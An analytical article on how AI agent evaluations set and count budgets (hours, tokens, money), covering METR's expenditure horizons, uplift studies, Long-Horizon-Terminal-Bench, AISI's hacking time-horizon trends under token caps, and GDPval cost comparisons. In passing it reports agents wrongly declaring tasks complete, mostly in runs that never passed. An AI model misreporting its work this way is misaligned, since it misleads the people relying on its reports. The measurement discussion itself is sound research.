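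An AI set at least one earlier record, so agents may already have found some of the easy improvements, which would make the horizons too short. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on this contest, and such training would make the horizons too long. METR did set aside earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, because Opus 4.7 recalled later records and copied their methods. When asked about records after the 78th, none of the models knew them.

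The results also quickly became outdated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. By September, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it performed strongly on a related test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun.

### Eight hours of a person's attention

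Most researchers now work with AI, so comparing a person with an agent leaves out the most common arrangement, in which the two work together. Using AI can also slow people down. In METR's study from early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, though in theory a person who uses an agent only where it helps should do at least as well as either alone.

That study has been hard to repeat. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who declined may well have been the people AI helped most, so the results probably understate its benefit. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

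METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoided the first difficulty by giving everyone AI. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to make a model fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

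A budget of active hours equalizes one input, the person's attention. It doesn't count tokens, experiments or the time that agents work while the person is away. At $150 an hour, saving 3.6 hours is worth $540. If the people with Fable 5 spent over $540 more on tokens and computing to reach the same result, they worked faster but at a higher total cost. A laboratory short of good researchers might accept that cost more readily than a small company would.

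The pilot also compares two models, so the 1.8 doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI at all. To measure that, *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of tasks, with estimates of how long each would take a person without AI. People would then do the tasks with each new model. With 50 tasks of about an hour each, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research or hacking. A large laboratory could afford this, but any error in the estimated unaided times would carry over into every result.

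### When the curves don't cross

The expenditure horizon exists only if the two curves cross, and it becomes unstable when their slopes are similar. In the invented task, if a better agent differed only in its score at $10,000, raising that score from 47 to 57 would move the horizon from $1,500 to $1,900. Raising it to 69 would move the horizon to $6,800, and at 71 the curves would no longer cross within the tested range. A chart of expenditure horizons over time could therefore show a sudden jump even if the scores rose smoothly.

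Once an agent wins at every budget, its expenditure horizon is infinite and can't show whether the next agent is better. Human-equivalent spending also fails when the agent's score is higher than any person's, because no point on the human curve matches it. METR notes that human-relative cost still works for scores that people can reach. If a person needs $1,000 for a certain score, an agent that needs $100 has a ratio of 10, and a later agent that needs $10 has a ratio of 100. The more interesting progress may be above those scores. For that range, METR suggests dropping the human comparison and reporting what the agent's own improvements cost, for example in dollars per 1% speedup.

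This is a serious limitation for a method that is only a few months old, given how quickly models are improving. The method will probably remain useful longest for large, open-ended projects, where people still gain more from extra time than models do, but human curves are also hardest to get for those projects.

### Planning for the deadline

A person with a one-day deadline looks for quick improvements, while a person with a week may spend two days reading before writing any code. If an evaluator records someone's score 8 hours into a 40-hour project, that score may be far below what the same person would have achieved with an 8-hour deadline. A human performance curve built from such scores makes people look worse at small budgets and helps the agent appear ahead early on.

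METR says that people and agents should ideally both know their budget and how their work will be scored, though it adds that nobody knows how much difference this makes. A fair test is affordable for agents, since the evaluator can start a new run for each budget, but expensive for people. Testing five people at each of three time budgets (2, 8 and 40 hours) would take 250 hours of work per task, or $37,500 at $150 an hour, and nobody could repeat a task without an advantage. The NanoGPT study has no data on people working to fixed budgets, because its contestants were volunteers who had no deadline and chose their own hours.

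Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal knowledge. In the redshift task from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, extra budget helped or hurt depending on what the agents had been told. It made no difference to a third group, which received the full procedure, because every run already matched the reference result. An expert brings this kind of background from years of training, which the budget doesn't count. If the agent's instructions leave it out, a comparison at equal budgets could still mostly measure who knew the procedure.

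## Whether to count tokens, money or hours

Testers can give models equal hours, tokens or money, and the choice can change which model scores higher. A time limit lets a model on a fast server do more work than one on a slow server. A token limit doesn't account for price, and a million tokens can cost 22 cents with one model and $10 with another. A dollar limit accounts for price but buys more tokens after every price cut, as happened with o3.

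### What goes into an hour

The clock time of a run is roughly

*T* = *N* ÷ *r* + *t*,

where *N* is the number of tokens the model writes, *r* is the number it writes per second and *t* is the time spent waiting for tools. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, measured all three for agents that design and test electrical equipment in simulation software. They ran an open model called Flash-Next on a small computer on their own premises and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which runs in the cloud. Both models solved the two tasks in the table.

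| Task | Model | Tokens written | Tokens per second | Model time | Tool time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a power converter | Flash-Next | 102,300 | 22.1 | 77 min | 2.4 min | 80 min |
| Build a power converter | GPT-6.1 Sol | 6,200 | 55.2 | 2 min | 0.5 min | 3 min |
| Locate a network fault | Flash-Next | 142,300 | 15.6 | 152 min | 25.3 min | 177 min |
| Locate a network fault | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7,200 | 38.2 | 3 min | 7.5 min | 11 min |

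On the converter task, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 2.5 times as fast as Flash-Next and needed about a sixteenth as many tokens. Better hardware would shrink the speed gap but not the token gap, which comes from how the models work. On the fault task, GPT-6.1 Sol spent most of its 11 minutes waiting for the simulator, so a faster model would have saved little time. A one-hour limit would have turned both of Flash-Next's successes into failures.

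### A leaderboard with a three-hour limit

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, tested 15 models on 77 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program, reproducing a published experiment and surviving as long as possible against a chess engine. They limited each task to three hours "for cost reasons" and ran the grader every 30 minutes. Tasks were scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and a score of 0.95 counted as solved. If an agent wrongly declared it had finished, the harness prompted it to continue.

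GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 and Kimi K3 solved 17. The median successful run took 57 minutes. About 42% of the solutions came after the first hour and 21% after the second.

With a one-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would still have ranked first, since it found over 90% of its solutions in the first hour. But Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have dropped from fourth to ninth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to 13th.

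Hunyuan hy4 was late mainly because its steps were slow. It took 141 seconds per step, while MiniMax M3, the fastest model, took 23. Three hours therefore allow about 77 steps for hy4 and 470 for MiniMax. But when hy4 solved a task, it typically took 58 steps, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 218 for MiniMax. At MiniMax's speed, 58 steps would take 22 minutes. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 147 steps, so a faster server would have helped it less.

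A step limit would remove the effect of slow servers. Within 50 steps, GPT-6 Astra solved 22 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, and no other model solved more than 10. But a step limit would also favour models that think for a long time within a step, which a clock limit penalises. Such thinking probably accounts for some of hy4's 141 seconds.

Several of the researchers work at Tencent, whose model ranks five places higher under the longer limit. That doesn't make three hours wrong, but another laboratory could have chosen one hour, also because of cost, and published a different ranking. The two Gemini models also ran in a different harness from the rest, which makes their positions harder to compare.

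### Longer runs and equal hardware

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used much longer time limits, giving six models 12 or 24 hours for each of 25 tasks that involved improving the software that trains and runs AI models. The scores have no fixed maximum, and the harness prompted agents to continue if they tried to finish early.

After a quarter of the time, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 84.0 to 79.2 on a score based on average rank. By halfway, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and the order of all six models stayed the same at every later check. However, three of the 25 individual tasks had a different leader at halfway than at the end, and two still did at three-quarters of the time. At the end, Claude had won 17 tasks and Astra six.

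An evaluator who wanted only the overall ranking could therefore have stopped the runs halfway through. Hu and colleagues emphasise that 135 of the 150 runs improved in the second half, but the median gain was only about 3%. The gain was more than 10% in 33 runs, which would matter to someone looking for the best possible solution. Each model attempted each task once, so chance may explain some of the late changes in the lead.

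They also compared one long run with two or four shorter ones that used the same total hours on graphics processors (GPU-hours). The best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score on small computing routines, 96.9% on larger components and 77.3% on complete training or serving systems. Four short runs in parallel finish in a quarter of the time, so a company in a hurry would lose nothing on the small routines but almost a quarter of the score on complete systems.

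This comparison covered only six tasks and two models. Astra did better on all six tasks with one long run, while Claude did better on three of them with short runs. The result fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that splitting a budget works only if each run is long enough to make progress.

GPU-hours here cover only the machines that the agents used for their experiments, not the computation that ran the models. With the same hardware and time limits, Qwen 3.8 Flash wrote 8.18 million visible tokens across the tasks and GLM 5.3 Flash wrote 3.60 million, so these limits still allowed very different amounts of model work.

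### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

Time limits are even harder to interpret when a system can work on many solutions at once. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get two 4.5-hour sessions, with three problems in each. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

Google and OpenAI both said they had kept to the International Math Olympiad's time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's system worked within the 4.5 hours, whereas its 2024 systems had needed two to three days. Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* as saying that its model had two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access.

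A student at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) can work for at most nine hours over two sessions. In the same time, a hundred copies of a model can do 900 hours of work and then submit the best answer. Google and OpenAI both used some form of parallel work. Google's system explored several solutions at once and combined them. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the team had scaled up parallel computing, partly with multiple agents, but declined to go into much detail. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said they had used a lot of computing on the sixth problem, for which the model gave no answer.

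Neither company's account gives the number of parallel attempts, the tokens used or the cost. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could not validate the methods or the amount of computing. They confirmed only that Google's submitted answers were complete and correct.

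In her article, the mathematician Emily Riehl compares a system that generates many solutions and chooses the best to several students who work separately and submit only the strongest answer. Students who did that would probably score higher too. Google had also given its system a collection of worked solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. The results are good evidence that the systems could solve the problems in 4.5 hours, but they don't show how the systems compare with a student given equal resources.

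Time still matters to the evaluator. Brown pointed out that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours, so very long tests slow down research.

### The argument for counting tokens

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stateless Language Agents* for limiting cumulative tokens, the total that all the agents in a system read and write. They point out that clock time depends on the model's speed, how long its experiments take and delays in the surrounding software. A time limit also lets a system with many agents use more computation than a system with one.

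Their own experiments illustrate the problem. They gave a system a billion tokens to make a small program run in fewer processor cycles and varied how many agents worked at once.

| Agents at work | Cycles after 250 million tokens | Hours taken | Cycles after 1 billion tokens | Hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,151 | 27.5 | 1,109 | 98.1 |
| 15 | 1,325 | 4.3 | 1,107 | 14.8 |

Fewer cycles are better, so the single agent is well ahead at 250 million tokens. But the 15 agents reached 1,107 cycles in 14.8 hours, while the single agent took 27.5 hours to reach 1,151. The larger group therefore does better in the same number of hours, but worse with the same number of tokens unless the token budget is large enough for the two to reach similar results.

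An evaluator who counts tokens must still decide how many to allow. Zhang and colleagues' system trailed its strongest rival on all four of their large software tasks at 175 million tokens and led on all four at 700 million. They ran each system only once on these tasks, but noise is unlikely to explain four reversals in the same direction.

They assume that the model and its settings stay the same, and their argument is much weaker when the models differ. The table uses Li and colleagues' figures from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. The last column shows the cost divided by the number of tokens.

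| Model | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 4.4 million | $3.71 | $0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.5 million | $10.07 | $0.22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 71.0 million | $21.44 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.5 million | $67.60 | $2.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 million | $397.16 | $10.08 |

At these rates, a limit of 10 million tokens allows about $2 of work by DeepSeek V4 Flash and $101 by GPT-6 Astra.

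Tokens can also take different amounts of computation within one model, because most of them come from re-reading stored history. In 693 runs of the power-electronics agents, only 6% of the tokens counted needed fresh computation. A limit on all tokens therefore penalises a harness that keeps a long history much more than its computation justifies.

This affects Zhang and colleagues' comparison. At the GPT-5.5 prices and mix of tokens they report, a billion tokens cost about $1,135 in their system and $982 in SwarmResearch, a rival that re-reads more stored text. On one of the software tasks, their system's tokens cost about 28% more. Their main result still holds by a wide margin, because their system matched SwarmResearch's final score on the small program with 93% fewer tokens. On another software task it needed only 9.6% fewer, so if the mix of tokens was similar there, it cost more to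 reach the same score.

### What the money buys

Counting money shows how much models differ in price. At list prices, one pass through all 77 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost from about $285 for Hunyuan hy4 to $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $5,200 and solved only five fewer tasks than Astra.

Most of this money went on failures. Every model spent between 83% and 99% of its total on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't, since a failing agent usually continues until the limit. The last hour was also the most expensive:

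| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Share of solutions | 58% | 21% | 21% |

A solution found in the third hour cost $708 on average, about eight times the $90 for one found in the first. The main reason is that the harness resends the history at every step. If an agent adds text at a steady rate, the first, second and third hours account for about 11%, 33% and 56% of everything it reads. The measured shares are close to these.

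Li and colleagues applied no discount for cached text, so they call the eightfold ratio an upper bound. Even if caching made all three hours cost the same, each solution in the third hour would still cost about 2.8 times as much, because there were fewer of them, but the third hour would look like much better value than it does in the published figures. Caching discounts could also narrow or widen the gap between $285 and $30,581, depending on how much each company takes off.

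Giving every model the same dollar limit would suit a buyer but would change the test drastically. At $20 per task, a typical hy4 run would be unaffected, while GPT-6 Astra could use only about 2 million tokens, a twentieth of its average, so a safety institute would learn very little about Astra.

Only money can cover everything an agent uses, but evaluators often leave out the cost of experiments. Zhang and colleagues, for example, exclude the computing used to run and check them. In METR's NanoGPT study, experiments accounted for most of the spending, and a token limit alone would not have controlled it. The practical solution is to limit runs by whichever unit suits the purpose and record the other two at every checkpoint, so that readers can see how the ranking would change under a different limit.

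### Telling the agent its limit

An agent can't detect that it is about to run out of time or tokens unless the harness reports how much it has used. The power-electronics study tested the effect of this information on tasks that required the agent to build a converter model from a written specification.

With a limit of 115,000 written tokens, Flash-Next succeeded in 1 of 48 runs. In 26 of those runs, it submitted the empty template unchanged because it reached the limit before building anything. Doubling the limit to 230,000 raised its successes to 32 of 62 runs.

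Li, Gunawardena and Li then tested a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with instructions that still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens and a harness that allowed 230,000. All four runs succeeded, compared with one of eight on the same two tasks when the harness enforced the 115,000 limit. The researchers conclude that the enforced limit is the one that matters.

Four runs can't show that models in general ignore stated limits. DeepSeek V4 Flash had no reliable way to stay within its 115,000-token limit because it had no count of the tokens it had used, whereas a person told to finish in an hour can check a clock.

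In the next experiment, the harness showed the agent what had been missing before, which was how many tokens it had used and how many remained after every tool call.

| | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 14 of 24 | 12 of 16 |
| Runs stopped by the limit | 10 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Runs stopped with a working model already saved | 4 of 24 | 0 of 16 |

The notice clearly helped the agent stop in time, and energy use per solved task fell by about 40%. The success rate rose from 58% to 75%, but this could easily be chance. These results come from one model on two tasks, so a stronger model might use the information differently.

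Token limits make score curves harder to trust when the agent can see how many tokens it has left, because it may stop sooner. So evaluators who publish a limit should also say whether the agent could see it and whether the harness kept the count up to date.

A notice can't help an agent that wrongly declares its task complete. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra first declared a task complete after a median of 7 minutes. Across the 15 models, 92% of all such declarations came in runs that never passed. Hu and colleagues describe three runs in which the harness prompted an agent to continue after it had declared its work complete. The agents then improved their scores by 7%, 14% and 25% within the original time limit.

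## Whether the limit changes the measured pace of progress

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Governments use such estimates to plan their defences. AISI had stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens. When it later repeated the estimate with a limit of 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

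A cap can make measured time horizons too short without changing how fast they grow. If it halved every model's horizon, for example, the horizons would still double just as often. The growth rate changes only if the cap shortens newer models' horizons by a larger proportion than older models'. AISI argues that it does, because newer models can do longer tasks and longer tasks need more tokens.

### Tokens and task length

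AISI compared token use with human working time on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task it took the cheapest success by any model, so the pattern can't simply reflect agents wasting tokens on long tasks. The fit was a power law:

tokens = *c* × (human time)^*k*,

where *c* is a constant and *k* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

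AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which imply a much steeper relation. Under the power law, a one-hour task should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a 40-hour week should need 13 to 40 times as many as an hour. AISI's figures instead rise about a thousandfold at each step, which would require a *k* of 1.7 to 1.9.

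AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, The Last Ones, fits the exponent better. Finishing it took at least 30 million tokens. If *k* is 1, that implies 1.5 million tokens for an hour-long task and 60 million for a week-long one. Some models have used up to a billion tokens on weeks of work in MirrorCode, so the power law may not hold for tasks that long. The exponent could also be too low, because tasks that need more than the largest budget are never solved and so are missing from the data.

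Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts a similar pattern for cost, in which doubling the spending lets a model complete a task about twice as long, until it nears the limit of its ability and returns diminish. Better models can complete longer tasks before returns diminish. If that's right, much of the growth in token use comes from models doing larger tasks, and a fixed spending cap will stop more and more of those tasks before they are finished.

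### An invented example

Suppose a company releases two models 12 months apart, and an evaluator tests both on equal numbers of 1-hour, 4-hour and 16-hour tasks. A successful run typically needs 0.5 million tokens per hour of human work. A cap of 2 million tokens per run allows all the successes on 1-hour tasks, half of those on 4-hour tasks and none on 16-hour tasks, while a cap of 20 million allows them all.

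| | Older model, 2 million | Older model, 20 million | Newer model, 2 million | Newer model, 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour tasks | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 4-hour tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 16-hour tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Average score | 30% | 33% | 43% | 63% |
| 50% time horizon | 1.8 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 8 hours |

(The horizons come from joining the points with straight lines on a logarithmic time scale.)

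The gap in average score between the older and newer models is 13 points with a cap of 2 million tokens and 30 points with a cap of 20 million. The smaller cap barely affects the older model, which fails most long tasks anyway. With the larger cap, the horizon doubles twice in the year, or every 6 months. With the smaller cap, it appears to double every 16 months, although the models are the same.

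### AISI's horizons at two caps

AISI reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

The 60% figure gives a rough idea of how the effect has grown. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. A trend 60% steeper doubles every 2.9 months and grows 17-fold. If the larger budget multiplies the frontier horizon by 7 now, it would have multiplied it by only about 2.4 a year earlier. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period and leaves out the newest models. But the cap seems to matter more than the choice of models, because leaving out any one model moved that estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0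 months.

In a separate check, the AI safety organisation Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget on hacking tasks from 2 million to 10 million tokens. The model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is a large jump for a fivefold increase in budget, but one model isn't enough to tell whether a larger budget makes the trend steeper.

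The cap could also affect estimates of how far freely downloadable models lag behind the frontier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Lyptus's estimate that one such model, GLM-5, is 5.7 months behind. If GLM-5 gains less from extra tokens than GPT-5.3 Codex does, the lag would be longer at larger budgets.

AISI's 14-hour figure is shaky because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which is 12 hours. Because the records are nearly perfect, the analysis uses a penalised logistic fit, which discourages extreme values and so keeps the horizon finite. How far the horizon extends beyond the longest tasks therefore depends partly on the penalty.

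Claude Mythos Preview already had a perfect record on the six longest tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget can't have improved its results on them. Any increase in its time horizon must have come from shorter tasks, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that the cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

### How to count a cut-off run

Statisticians call an observation like a cut-off run "censored". Lotan and colleagues consider an agent that would need *T* steps to succeed, under a cap of *C* steps. The evaluator sees only the smaller of *T* and *C*, and whether the agent succeeded in time. If it didn't, the evaluator learns only that *T* is greater than *C*.

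If 50 of 100 runs succeed, 20 end in a wrong answer and 30 hit the cap, counting the cut-off runs as failures gives a score of 50%, though the success rate without a cap could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Dropping the cut-off runs gives 50 out of 70, or 71%. This assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is probably too generous, since the longest runs tend to be on harder tasks.

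Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They estimate the chance of an event, such as death, in each period among the patients still under observation. But an agent's run can end in more than one way, so *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models correct answers, wrong answers and unfinished work as separate outcomes. More tokens might have let a run that hit the cap succeed, but they can't help a run that has already submitted its only answer and got it wrong.

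None of these methods can show what happens beyond the cap without assuming a shape for the curve. It is safer to run agents with a large budget and apply smaller caps to the records afterwards. AISI fits its horizons to "token-censored success rates", which appears to mean that a run counts as a success at 2.5 million tokens only if it had solved the task by then.

*Beyond Success Rate* found almost no benefit from larger budgets for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one set of hacking exercises, but only because the model's runs had a low limit from the start, so the result doesn't show whether a higher limit would have helped.

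### Do newer models always gain more?

AISI's finding about trends covers only hacking. McFadyen and colleagues ran a broader test. For each model, they calculated how much the score rose with each tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where the model solves 5% of tasks to the point where its curve flattens. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare these gains with the models' release dates. The correlation is 1 if every newer model gains more than every older one, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if every newer model gains less.

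| Benchmark | Models | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 10 | +0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 6 | +0.60 |
| Terminal-Bench | 6 | +0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 6 | +0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | +0.07 |
| HealthBench | 6 | −0.07 |

Only the hacking result is well supported. With six models, a correlation of 0.60 means the newer model gained more in 12 of 15 pairs, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. All the models in the table also come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

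The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found no consistent trend over time in the gain per token. This need not contradict AISI's finding, because MIRI also found that the largest useful budget has grown, which is enough to make measured progress look faster under a higher limit. Suppose two models both gain 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but the older one levels off at 5 million tokens and the newer one at 50 million. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million adds 3 points for the older model and 13 for the newer.

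A low cap can also exaggerate progress when newer models are more efficient. If an old model needs 4 million tokens for a task and a new one needs 1 million, a cap of 2.5 million makes the new model look as if it has gained an ability, when it only needs fewer tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' hacking data, newer models needed about 75% fewer tokens per solved task, so AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens suggests that the growth in what models could solve outweighed the savings. The balance may be different for other tasks. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

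The time a task takes a human only roughly predicts how many tokens a model needs for it, and AISI reports significant variation around its power law. A trend in time horizons also averages across tasks, including the minority on which newer models do worse than their predecessors.

Tests with a fixed cap can still show progress. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens added at most 59%. A policymaker who saw only the 10-million-token results would have underestimated the newest models but still seen the upward trend.

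### Finding a large enough budget

As a remedy, AISI proposes a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens don't let a model complete any new tasks. It is still working on the definition and has not published budgets for particular tests.

A similar measure already exists for models that answer questions without tools. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a minimum sufficient budget as the smallest token budget at which a model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays there at every larger budget. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, the minimum was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, no budget qualified because accuracy never settled.

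The 95% rule would be risky in a safety test. A model that solves 60 hacking tasks without a cap could fail three of them with a cap and still meet the rule, and those three might be the most dangerous. AISI's version, based on reach, is better suited to safety tests. Both have a practical flaw, though, because the evaluator has to pay for the expensive runs to find out whether cheaper ones would have been enough.

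McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to compare generations of models at the same budgets, over a large range. If a new model needs 100 million tokens, older models whose scores were still rising at 50 million must be rerun at the larger budget, or the trend line will mix results from two budgets. Older models whose scores had already levelled off can probably keep them.

### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

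The cheapest way to forecast a model's score at a larger token budget is to extend the curve of its scores at smaller budgets. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If that pattern held, a model that scored 40% with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million would score 60% with 100 million.

Jorgensen and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between tasks. On any one task, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which rises over a fairly narrow range of token budgets. That range varies from task to task, so adding many of these curves together gives something close to a straight line. The line can continue only while the test contains more tasks that the model can solve with a larger budget.

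A forecaster might instead try to estimate how the risk of failure changes as an agent works. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, first found that a constant risk per minute of human working time explained METR's data well, and later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves can't show whether it does. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 5%. Among runs that haven't yet failed, the average risk is 27.5% in the first hour but about 15% in the third, because most runs of the riskier tasks have already failed. The risk on each task stays the same throughout. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish this effect from a risk that falls during the task.

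*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* comes closer to a working forecast. It fits a statistical model to 1,400 questions, with ten answers per question at six token budgets, and predicts the chance of at least one success in up to ten attempts on 1,387 other questions. The method allows for differences between questions, which affect how much repeated attempts help. Two attempts raise a 50% score to 75% if every question has a 50% chance of success, but leave it at 50% if the language model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The predictions cover the same six budgets as the fitted data, so they don't test whether results at small budgets can predict results at larger ones.

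AISI says it is still developing forecasting methods. Jorgensen and colleagues can already distinguish successive generations of models using short runs, which might be enough to show that progress continues. Predicting a new model's score at 50 million tokens is much harder, because older models' results are least informative about the tasks that the new model will be the first to solve.

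## Whether AI agents are cheaper than people, and whether that is changing

GPT-5 can produce a spreadsheet, report or slide deck about 90 times as fast as an experienced professional, and at 1/474 of the cost. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) calculated these ratios in *GDPval* from 220 tasks in 44 occupations. But once they counted the time people would spend checking and redoing the model's work, the savings fell to about 11% of the time and 15% of the money.

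### What checking and rework cost

The experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, which is worth $361 at the median wages for their occupations. The ratios imply that GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and cost about 76 cents. But in blind comparisons, expert graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human's only 39% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore imagine an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

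*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the cost of the model's attempt, *R* the cost of reviewing it, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the cost of doing the task by hand. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86, so for GPT-5 the total is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307.

If the expert instead keeps rerunning the model until it succeeds, the expected cost is (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*, or about $222. The table shows how many times cheaper each method is than an expert without AI. A figure below 1 means using the model costs more.

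| Model | Win rate | Model's bill alone | One try, then fix it | Retry until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o costs by far the least to run, but it is the only model in the table that loses money. On these averages, a single try saves money only if the win rate is above about 24%. Token prices hardly matter, since making GPT-5 free would take 76 cents off a cost of $307. Even a model that won every comparison would cost about a quarter as much as the expert, because the review would still cost $86.

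Some of the assumptions bias the comparison against the model. The formula assumes that a person redoes every task the model didn't win, but when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If people redid only those, they would redo at most 18% of all tasks, and the average cost would fall to about $150. The review time is probably also too long, because the graders were ranking two or more pieces of work. The comparison also leaves out the review that a person's work would usually get.

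Other assumptions favour the model. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and the formula doesn't include the cost of the damage. The tasks also came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context.

These models are now old. If a newer model won 80% of comparisons, the average cost with one try would be about $159, or $168 if each attempt cost $10. For this kind of office work, the win rate and review time affect the average cost much more than the price of running the model does.

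### Ord's hourly costs

The cost of running the model matters more for long agent runs, which can cost hundreds of dollars. If time horizons triple every year and the cost of reaching them also triples, agents will continue to cost the same relative to people. If the cost grows faster, agents become less competitive even as their time horizons improve. In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this may be happening.

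Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 per hour. The hours are human working hours, so the figure can be compared directly with a wage.

METR's total spending on each model doesn't give this figure, because METR often keeps agents running long after they stop improving. Ord used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent per task. He marked two points on each curve:

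- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. At this point, spending 1% more extends the horizon by 1%. Beyond it, each extra dollar buys less.
- The saturation point is where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%. Ord accepts that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

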